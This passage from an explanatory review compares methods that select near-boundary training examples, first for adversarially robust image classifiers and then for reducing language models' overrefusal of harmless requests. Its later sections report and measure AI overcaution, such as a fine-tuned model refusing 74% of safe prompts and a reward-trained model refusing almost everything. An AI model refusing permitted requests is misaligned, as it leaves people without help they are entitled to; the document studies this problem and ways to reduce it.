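This guarantee covers only clean accuracy, because two networks can predict the same class for an image even when their decision boundaries lie at different distances from it.

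Yang and colleagues report no loss of clean accuracy after deleting 50% of CIFAR-10, or 30% of CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. Accuracy dropped sharply when they deleted more, because the remaining images no longer represented the classes as a whole. A second version of their method reduces this problem by grouping the images by step count and taking the same number from each group where group sizes allow. So even for clean accuracy, a small training set needs images far from the boundary.

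Ramesh, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *The Easy Path to Robustness*, recommend keeping the easy images instead. Their method, EasyCore, trains an ordinary network, averages the size of the gradient of each image's loss with respect to the input over all epochs, and keeps the images with the lowest averages. Ramesh and colleagues argue that these images are typical of their classes and far from the boundary, so training on them gives a smoother boundary.

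The table gives accuracy in per cent for networks trained with TRADES on either easy or randomly chosen images. The attack was 20-step PGD at 8/255 for the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet-100.

| Dataset | Share kept | Easy, clean | Easy, PGD | Random, clean | Random, PGD |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 68.05 | 38.71 | 66.94 | 36.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 60% | 79.45 | 48.01 | 78.07 | 46.27 |
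| CIFAR-100 | 20% | 39.12 | 19.90 | 34.72 | 14.05 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60% | 50.25 | 25.53 | 47.54 | 22.40 |
| ImageNet-100 | 20% | 53.94 | 43.66 | 52.30 | 41.78 |
| ImageNet-100 | 40% | 64.06 | 51.66 | 63.12 | 52.76 |

Training on easy images gave higher robust accuracy than training on random ones in every row except the last. But Ramesh and colleagues give no figures for training on the full datasets, so the results don't show that deleting hard images is better than keeping them. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose from 44.50% to 48.01% when they kept 60% of the images instead of 40%, so more data was still helping. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding that deleting too many hard images lowers robust accuracy.

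EasyCore can also remove misclassified images far from the boundary. For a logistic classifier, the size of the loss gradient is the slope times the gap between the label and the predicted probability. In the example, this is 0.6 for A, 3.3 for the misclassified point (1.5, 1.2), and almost 5 for the origin if its label is positive. EasyCore would therefore remove the origin first, although it is far from the boundary, then (1.5, 1.2), and then A. Part of the gain may come from deleting wrong labels and other errors.

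With ordinary training, EasyCore made networks slightly harder to fool but lowered their clean accuracy. Networks trained on 60% of CIFAR-10 reached a clean accuracy of 89.57% with easy images and 93.30% with random ones. Their robust accuracy was 56.11% with easy images and 49.51% with random ones, but the attack's budget was only 0.8/255. The lower clean accuracy fits Yang and colleagues' claim that harder images help define the boundary.

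### How much do the definitions explain?

The studies count different images as close to the boundary, and they do different things with the rest.

| Method | Images selected | Share of data | Attack in the test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BulletTrain | Correct, but expected to fail under a full attack | 26–30% | PGD | 1.9 to 2.2 times as fast with little or no loss, if robust examples get two steps |
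| RAST-AT | One FGSM step changes the prediction | Depends on the budget; 4% and 10% in two comparisons | Patches on a robot arm | Training time of 43 seconds instead of 149 |
| Small-margin selection | Logit margin near zero, on either side | 25% | PGD | Beat random choice on CIFAR-10 in one test but not in a rerun |
| AGAT | Logits change most under augmentation | 20–30% | PGD | Beat full attacks on three datasets, with a weak baseline on CIFAR-10 |
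| RAAT | Correct, but fail at a tenth of the budget | Not stated, probably a few per cent | AutoAttack | Small gains from weaker attacks on these images and a consistency term |
| BoundarySet | Fewest PGD steps to an error | 50–70% kept without loss | None, aims at clean accuracy | Clean accuracy preserved |
| EasyCore | Smallest average input gradient | 5–60% kept | PGD | Usually more robust than random subsets |

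Most of the apparent conflict between BulletTrain and RAAT comes from their different definitions of a boundary point. An image 4/255 from the boundary is a boundary example in BulletTrain but not a boundary sample in RAAT, and both methods give it a full attack. They differ over correctly classified images less than 0.8/255 away, which Hua and colleagues did not test separately. BulletTrain's boundary group is probably about ten times as large as RAAT's, so a network's robustness could depend heavily on the larger group but very little on the smaller one.

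The two coreset studies also conflict less than they seem to, because one selects data for clean accuracy and the other for robust accuracy. EasyCore is harder to reconcile with BulletTrain. EasyCore deletes hard images, while BulletTrain uses most of its attack steps on images near the boundary. The two groups of images may overlap only partly, since EasyCore measures difficulty in an ordinary network and BulletTrain uses the network being adversarially trained. Nobody has compared the two selections on the same network.

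Small-margin selection beat random choice by 10 points in one CIFAR-10 test and not at all in another. Both tests used the same rule, so differing definitions cannot explain the discrepancy. Results also conflict for images that already withstand attacks. BulletTrain lost 4.5 points of robust accuracy when it attacked only 26% of the images, whereas Ye et al. and Asante et al. attacked a similar share or less and reported gains on CIFAR-10. BulletTrain's result deserves more weight because it started from a much stronger baseline.

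A direct test would divide the training images into bands by distance from the boundary, withhold the attack from the same number of images in each band, and compare the resulting robustness under AutoAttack with the robustness when the same number of images is chosen at random. None of these studies did this, so they don't show how much an image at a given distance contributes to robustness.

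## Can the same method correct language models that refuse harmless requests?

A chat model that answers some requests and refuses others sorts its inputs into two classes. It can make the error of overrefusal, refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Training the model on such requests paired with helpful answers reduces overrefusal, sometimes by a lot, and in the better experiments the model still refuses nearly as many harmful requests as before. There is less evidence that selecting the requests by their distance from a decision boundary helps, partly because nobody has a good measure of that distance for text.

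### What counts as near when the input is a sentence

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it may answer a request one time and refuse the same request the next. If B(x) is the probability that the model refuses request x, the decision boundary is the set of requests for which B(x) = 0.5.

The people who deploy the model also have a policy about what it should refuse, and that policy has its own boundary. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, write the policy as a function that equals 1 for requests in a harmful set H and 0 for all others. Overrefusal means that B(x) is high for a request outside H. If reviewers cannot agree whether a request belongs in H, it is an ambiguous input like those discussed earlier, and no training method can determine whether it belongs there.

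Distance to either boundary is hard to define. "How do I get into my house without a key?" and "How do I get into their house without a key?" differ by one word, but they may call for different responses. Changing one word may change a request's correct label, which a change of 8/255 almost never does to an image, so every altered request needs its own label. Bisection also has no halfway point to test between "my" and "their", and moving a sentence's internal representation instead has the drawback already seen with the film reviews.

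People can make near-boundary pairs by hand. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Artzi and colleagues (2020) proposed that experts on a dataset make small, meaningful changes to its test examples, usually changing the correct label. The original and its altered versions form a contrast set. If two examples have different correct labels and a model gets both right, its boundary must lie between them. However, experts choose each pair to straddle the correct boundary, and the model's own boundary may be nowhere near the pair. Most of the methods for images start from the model's boundary instead.

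### Collecting harmless look-alikes

Writing pairs by hand is slow. Pan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs*, automated the search for harmless requests that models refuse. Their method, RASS, uses a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that it computes at each layer while reading a prompt:

1. A language model, Mixtral 8×7B, writes harmful seed prompts in seven languages and 12 categories, 2,000 for each combination.
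2. The same model rewrites each seed into five prompts that look harmful but are not. For example, a request to break into a house becomes a request from someone who has lost their keys.
3. Six models (Llama 2 and DeepSeek-R1 in three sizes each) respond to the rewritten prompts. Those that enough of the models refuse become anchors, 120 per language.
4. For the model under study, RASS takes the last layer's hidden state at the end of each prompt and reduces it with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the few directions in which the data vary most. It then computes the direction from the average harmful prompt to the average anchor.
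5. It ranks the remaining candidates by how closely they follow that direction, removes any that a moderation step judges harmful, and keeps the highest-scoring ones.

If g(x) is the reduced hidden state of prompt x, $\bar g_H$ is the average for harmful prompts and $\bar g_A$ is the average for anchors, the score is

$$\frac{(g(x) - \bar g_H) \cdot (\bar g_A - \bar g_H)}{\|g(x) - \bar g_H\| \, \|\bar g_A - \bar g_H\|}$$

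This is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, so its highest value is 1.

The resulting benchmark, MORBench, has 8,400 prompts, with 100 selected for each of the 84 combinations of language and category. The table compares how often models refused the English prompts in the full candidate pool and in the selected set.

| Model | Whole pool | Selected by RASS |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 2 7B | 6.0% | 61.3% |
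| Llama 2 13B | 5.7% | 32.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 5.6% | 35.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 5.2% | 8.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| ChatGLM3 6B | 1.5% | 4.3% |
| Baichuan2 13B | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.3% | 0.8% |

The selection raised the refusal rate for every model, but only Llama 2 refused a large share of the selected prompts. Llama 2 was also used to choose the anchors, so its results are not an independent test. ChatGLM3 and Baichuan2 were not used to choose them, and their refusal rates rose by only one to three percentage points. The effect was much weaker outside English. Llama 2 7B refused 16% of the selected prompts in Japanese, 6% in Chinese and 1% in Italian.

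RASS saves computation because it processes each candidate once, whereas confirming a refusal normally means generating a whole response and having another model judge it.

### Does the ranking measure distance to a boundary?

Pan and colleagues describe the selected prompts as lying near the safety boundary, but they are selected by an angle, which doesn't measure distance from the boundary. Suppose that in a reduced space of two dimensions, the harmful prompts average (0, 0), the anchors average (1, 0), and the model stops refusing where the first coordinate reaches 2. A candidate at (0.1, 0) is 1.9 from the boundary and gets the highest possible score, 1. A candidate at (1.9, 0.5) is only 0.1 from the boundary but ranks lower, with a score of 0.97.

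Another problem is that models refuse the harmful prompts and, by design, most models refuse the anchors too. The direction therefore runs between two groups on the refusal side of the model's boundary. It may help separate harmful prompts from harmless ones that models refuse, but it doesn't necessarily point towards the boundary. PCA can also discard a direction that matters for refusal if the prompts vary little along it. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a straight line can separate the groups, which may not be true for every kind of safety boundary.

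The refusal rates that Pan and colleagues report show that RASS finds prompts on the wrong side of Llama 2's boundary, but not how far across it they are. They used settings that always give the same response to a given prompt, so a refused prompt could be close to the boundary or deep inside the refusal region. Sampling many responses to each prompt would help, because a prompt near the boundary should get a mixture of answers and refusals.

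### The effect of training on the selected prompts

Pan and colleagues then trained two models on 2,400 selected prompts with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a preferred response more likely relative to a rejected one. The preferred responses came from GPT-4o and the rejected ones from the model being trained. For comparison, they also trained on prompts drawn at random from the pool. The table gives refusal rates on MORBench and on OR-Bench-1k, an existing set of harmless prompts that models often refuse.

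| Model | Training prompts | MORBench | OR-Bench-1k |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 2 | None | 32.6% | 76.5% |
| Llama 2 | Random | 32.3% | 75.1% |
| Llama 2 | Selected by RASS | 31.8% | 73.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | None | 25.4% | 52.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | Random | 24.7% | 50.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | Selected by RASS | 23.9% | 49.5% |

Selected prompts did better than random ones in all four comparisons, but by at most 1.3 percentage points. After training, Llama 2 still refused nearly three-quarters of the prompts in OR-Bench-1k.

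One possible reason is the choice of rejected responses. Llama 2 refused only about a third of the MORBench prompts, so many of the rejected responses to similar training prompts may have been ordinary answers. Pan and colleagues do not mention filtering these out. If they did not, much of the training may have taught the model to prefer GPT-4o's answers to its own, and had little to do with refusal.

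They conclude that training preserved safety, but they don't report how often the model refused harmful requests after training. The small fall in overrefusal could therefore mean that the model became more likely to answer requests in general, including harmful ones. Ruling that out would require tests on both sides of the boundary.

### Pairing harmful and harmless requests on one topic

López-Ávila and colleagues ran such tests. They wanted a model to refuse to write political propaganda or targeted persuasion but still answer factual questions about the same political topics. A civics tutor might need this policy, since a filter that blocks politics entirely would be useless to it.

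Their method is a form of self-distillation, meaning that the model learns from responses it generated itself. The main experiments use Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters:

1. A generator writes about 40,000 harmful political prompts.
2. Qwen3-8B responds to each one with an added instruction to refuse, and a separate model, WildGuard, checks that the response is a refusal.
3. The generator turns harmful prompts into harmless counterparts on the same topic, and Qwen3-8B answers these without the added instruction. About 5,000 of them go into the training data.
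4. Training raises the probability of the refusals to harmful prompts. For harmless prompts, it penalizes departures from the original model's predictions.

One pair concerns the Australian Border Force and a refugee policy from 2020. The harmless prompt asks what role the force played in carrying out the policy. The other asks the model to argue that its enforcement was malicious and deserves condemnation. Like the hand-made contrast pairs, these machine-made pairs have one prompt on each side of the boundary between harmless and harmful requests. Two fifths of the pairs contain only clear requests, two fifths contain only borderline ones, and a fifth mix the two, so some pairs are closer to the boundary than others.

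In step 2, a single attempt failed to produce a refusal for 19.88% of the prompts. Dropping these prompts may remove the hardest examples. Retrying them with stronger instructions reduced that share to 0.20%.

Training on refusals alone caused severe overrefusal. With the retried data, Qwen3-8B's refusal rate on harmful political prompts rose from 9.47% to 84.75%, and its rate of unsafe responses on three general safety benchmarks fell from 26.26% to 0.14%. But testing only harmful requests would have missed that the model also refused 74% of the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, which contain wording associated with harm, up from 2% before training.

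López-Ávila and colleagues tested models near the policy's boundary on 1,539 pairs of prompts kept out of training. In one comparison, adding the harmless counterparts cut refusals of the harmless prompts from 32.94% to 4.16%, but refusals of the harmful ones also fell, from 91.88% to 87.72%. The model mistakenly refused 443 fewer harmless prompts and failed to refuse 64 more harmful ones. The researchers do not report how often the model got both prompts in a pair right, but from these figures, the share was at most 67.1% before and at least 83.6% after. The model's boundary therefore now separates the two prompts in many more pairs.

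They repeated the comparison with a second model and slightly different training data. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | Harmless counterparts | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Unsafe responses, general benchmarks | XSTest safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B | No | 90.6 | 53.0 | 18.5 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 87.8 | 4.6 | 18.2 | 13.2 |
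| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | No | 85.3 | 82.0 | 45.5 | 18.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Yes | 81.0 | 28.7 | 44.0 | 19.2 |

The last two columns hardly change, so the counterparts did not make the models more willing to answer everything. The repair also did not spread, since a model that has learned to answer factual questions about politics still refuses about as many of XSTest's safe prompts as before.

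Some of the smaller differences are uncertain. When López-Ávila and colleagues repeated three training runs with a different random seed, refusal of harmful prompts varied by up to 3.1 points and refusal of harmless ones by up to 6.5. The increase in missed harmful requests is close to the size of that variation, although it appeared in both models. The drop in overrefusal is far larger than the variation between seeds.

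It is less clear that the pairing caused the improvement. López-Ávila and colleagues did not compare the counterparts with an equal number of unpaired harmless political prompts, which might have worked as well. The held-out pairs also came from an earlier version of the same generator, and the researchers used WildGuard both to check refusals in the training data and to identify them in the test. All the results concern politics.

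The source of the training answers also affects how often a language model refuses, which isn't an issue for an image classifier whose label is a single word. Qwen3-8B refused 15.2% of XSTest's safe prompts when trained on general harmless prompts with another model's answers. It refused 5.2% when trained on its own verified answers to almost exactly the same prompts, though its unsafe responses increased modestly. Training on another 11,955 harmless prompts with dangerous-looking wording, such as "liquidate assets" in a business setting, also reduced refusals on XSTest.

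### Why correct labels are not enough

Language models can still refuse harmless requests after training in which every harmless example has a helpful answer. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, looked for the cause in how training on one request affects the model's response to another.

For a harmless request x that the model tends to refuse, let y be a helpful answer and y′ a refusal. The model's preference for refusing is

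$$m(x) = \ln p(y'|x) - \ln p(y|x)$$

Let g be the gradient of the loss for the helpful answer, g′ the gradient of the loss for the refusal, and h the average gradient from a batch of harmful requests. One small training step on those harmful requests, with learning rate η, changes the preference by approximately

$$\eta \,(g' - g) \cdot h$$

If h resembles g′ more than it resembles g, learning to refuse the harmful requests also makes the model more likely to refuse x. For example, if h has an overlap of 0.8 with g′ and 0.1 with g, one step with η = 0.01 raises the preference for refusing x by 0.007. This happens even if x is labeled correctly, because the step doesn't use x's label. In the two-point example, moving the line away from A likewise brought it close to B.

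In Llama-2-7B-Chat, Chen and colleagues found the pattern this explanation requires. Gradients from harmful requests were very similar to one another, so their effects add up. This similarity may arise because refusals repeat the same phrases. These gradients also overlapped more with g′ than with g. Gradients from ordinary harmless requests varied more and had little in common with those from harmful requests.

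Chen and colleagues also plotted the hidden states in two dimensions. Harmful requests and their harmless look-alikes were visibly separate at layer 13 of 32 and overlapped more in later layers. This could be a problem for RASS, which ranks prompts by the last layer, although Pan and colleagues saw separate clusters at that layer in plots of the same kind. Groups that overlap in two dimensions can still be separate in the full space, so neither set of plots is strong evidence.

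The training method, GOAL, has two parts. The first finds the ten main directions among the gradients from harmful requests and removes them from the gradient of every harmless look-alike. If the only such direction were (1, 0), a gradient of (3, 4) would become (0, 4). The second part adds another loss, which pushes apart the last layer's hidden states for harmful requests and harmless look-alikes.

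The first part does not remove the effect in the formula, because GOAL changes only the steps on the look-alikes and leaves the gradients from harmful requests as they are. By the same kind of calculation, removing part of a look-alike's gradient helps only if a step along that part would have raised the log-probability of refusing more than that of answering. Chen and colleagues say that their projected step has the more favourable effect on the preference.

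They trained on 500 requests: 200 harmful, 200 ordinary and 100 harmless look-alikes from three collections. The table compares GOAL with ordinary fine-tuning on the same kind of data. The first three columns give the percentage of harmless look-alikes that the model answered. None of the training data came from OKTest. The last column gives a percentage safety score on four sets of harmful requests.

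| Model | Training | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | OKTest | Safety |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma-7B | None | 69.8 | 62.3 | 64.0 | 97.5 |
| Gemma-7B | Ordinary | 80.9 | 58.1 | 74.7 | 97.7 |
| Gemma-7B | GOAL | 92.0 | 70.1 | 87.3 | 98.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | None | 80.0 | 26.5 | 76.0 | 99.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | Ordinary | 89.8 | 66.0 | 92.3 | 97.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | GOAL | 95.1 | 77.0 | 97.0 | 98.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | None | 75.1 | 20.0 | 72.0 | 99.8 |
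| Llama-2-13B | Ordinary | 89.8 | 59.0 | 94.0 | 99.8 |
| Llama-2-13B | GOAL | 92.9 | 73.0 | 97.0 | 99.8 |

For the two Llama models, most of the improvement comes from ordinary training on a small set that includes 100 look-alikes. On OR-Bench-Hard, this training raised the share of requests Llama-2-7B answered by almost 40 points, and GOAL added 11 more. These effects are far larger than RASS's, but the models, training data and judges differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how the requests were chosen.

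After ordinary training with correct labels, Gemma answered fewer of the harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard than before, which is the problem Chen and colleagues set out to explain. GOAL reversed this decline.

Both parts of GOAL contributed. On OR-Bench-Hard, Llama-2-7B answered 72.0% of requests with the gradient projection alone, 69.0% with the separation of hidden states alone, and 77.0% with both. These results support the explanation but don't prove it, and Chen and colleagues caution that their analysis does not show that overlapping gradients are the only cause of overrefusal. They also didn't measure how far any request was from the model's boundary, or compare look-alikes at different distances.

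### Keeping answers away from a filter's threshold

Many deployed systems have a second classifier, a safety filter that reads each answer and replaces it with a refusal if it seems harmful. When the filter blocks a harmless answer, the user sees that as an overrefusal too. In *Don't Walk the Line*, Ball and Haupt (2026) leave the filter's boundary where it is and train the generator, the model that writes the answers, to avoid answers near that boundary. They call this method Boundary Guidance.

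The filter gives each answer a score t between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be unsafe, and blocks it at 0.5 or above. Ball and Haupt train the generator by reinforcement learning with the reward

$$R = u + |t - 0.5|$$

where u is a separate model's rating of the answer's usefulness. An answer with a score of 0.45 gets through the filter but earns only 0.05 from the second term, while a score of 0.02 earns 0.48. Unlike the other methods for text, this one has an exact measure of closeness, because the filter's score is a number with a known threshold. It is still a score and not a distance between answers.

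The second term rewards distance from the threshold equally on both sides, so an answer with a score of 0.98 also earns 0.48. It rewards clearly unsafe answers because they should be easy to block. Ball and Haupt prove that the whole system does worst at the threshold if showing an answer never becomes more valuable as t rises, blocking it never becomes less valuable, and the threshold is set optimally. But other answers can tie for worst. If showing an answer is worth 1 − 2t and blocking it is always worth 0, an answer at 0.1 is worth 0.8, but answers at 0.5 and 0.9 are both worth 0, even though the answer at 0.9 earns 0.4 more from the distance term.

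Tests of the method covered four models, with Llama Guard 2 as the filter. GPT-4.1 rated the helpfulness (1 to 4) and harmfulness (0 to 3) of what the user would see. Each cell in the table gives helpfulness, then harmfulness.

| Model | Before training | Usefulness only | Distance only | Both (Boundary Guidance) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2.13 / 0.27 | 2.38 / 0.15 | 1.40 / 0.01 | 2.26 / 0.17 |
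| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.72 / 0.19 | 2.76 / 0.03 | 2.75 / 0.03 | 2.75 / 0.04 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.63 / 0.07 | 2.65 / 0.11 | 2.67 / 0.01 | 2.66 / 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.77 / 0.14 | 2.79 / 0.05 | 2.80 / 0.05 | 2.71 / 0.03 |

Training with Boundary Guidance made every model less harmful, and the helpfulness of the three larger ones changed little. Training with usefulness as the only reward produced most of the same results. Adding the distance term clearly helped only Gemma, and it made the smallest and largest models slightly less helpful. The results come from one training run per setting.

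When the reward was only distance from the filter's boundary, the smallest model learned to refuse almost everything, and its helpfulness on ordinary requests fell from 3.14 to 1.24. Refusals earn a high reward because they are clearly safe and therefore far from the boundary. Rewarding distance can thus make the generator overrefuse, so the reward must also favor answering.

Weaker filters caused a similar loss of helpfulness. With distance as the only reward, training Qwen2.5-7B against a filter with two billion parameters reduced helpfulness from 2.99 to 2.10. Distance is also unreliable when the filter is confidently wrong about an answer, and Ball and Haupt warn that training could produce more such answers.

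The experiment is a weak test of overrefusal because its harmless requests were everyday instructions, and at least 99% of the answers to them already scored below 0.1 or above 0.9 before training. For the three larger models, Boundary Guidance raised helpfulness on these requests by 0.03 to 0.11 points. Ball and Haupt report no results on harmless look-alikes such as those in XSTest, where a filter is more likely to block an answer by mistake. They also rescored the distance-only models with a second judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash. By its scores, helpfulness rose for the largest model and fell for the other three.
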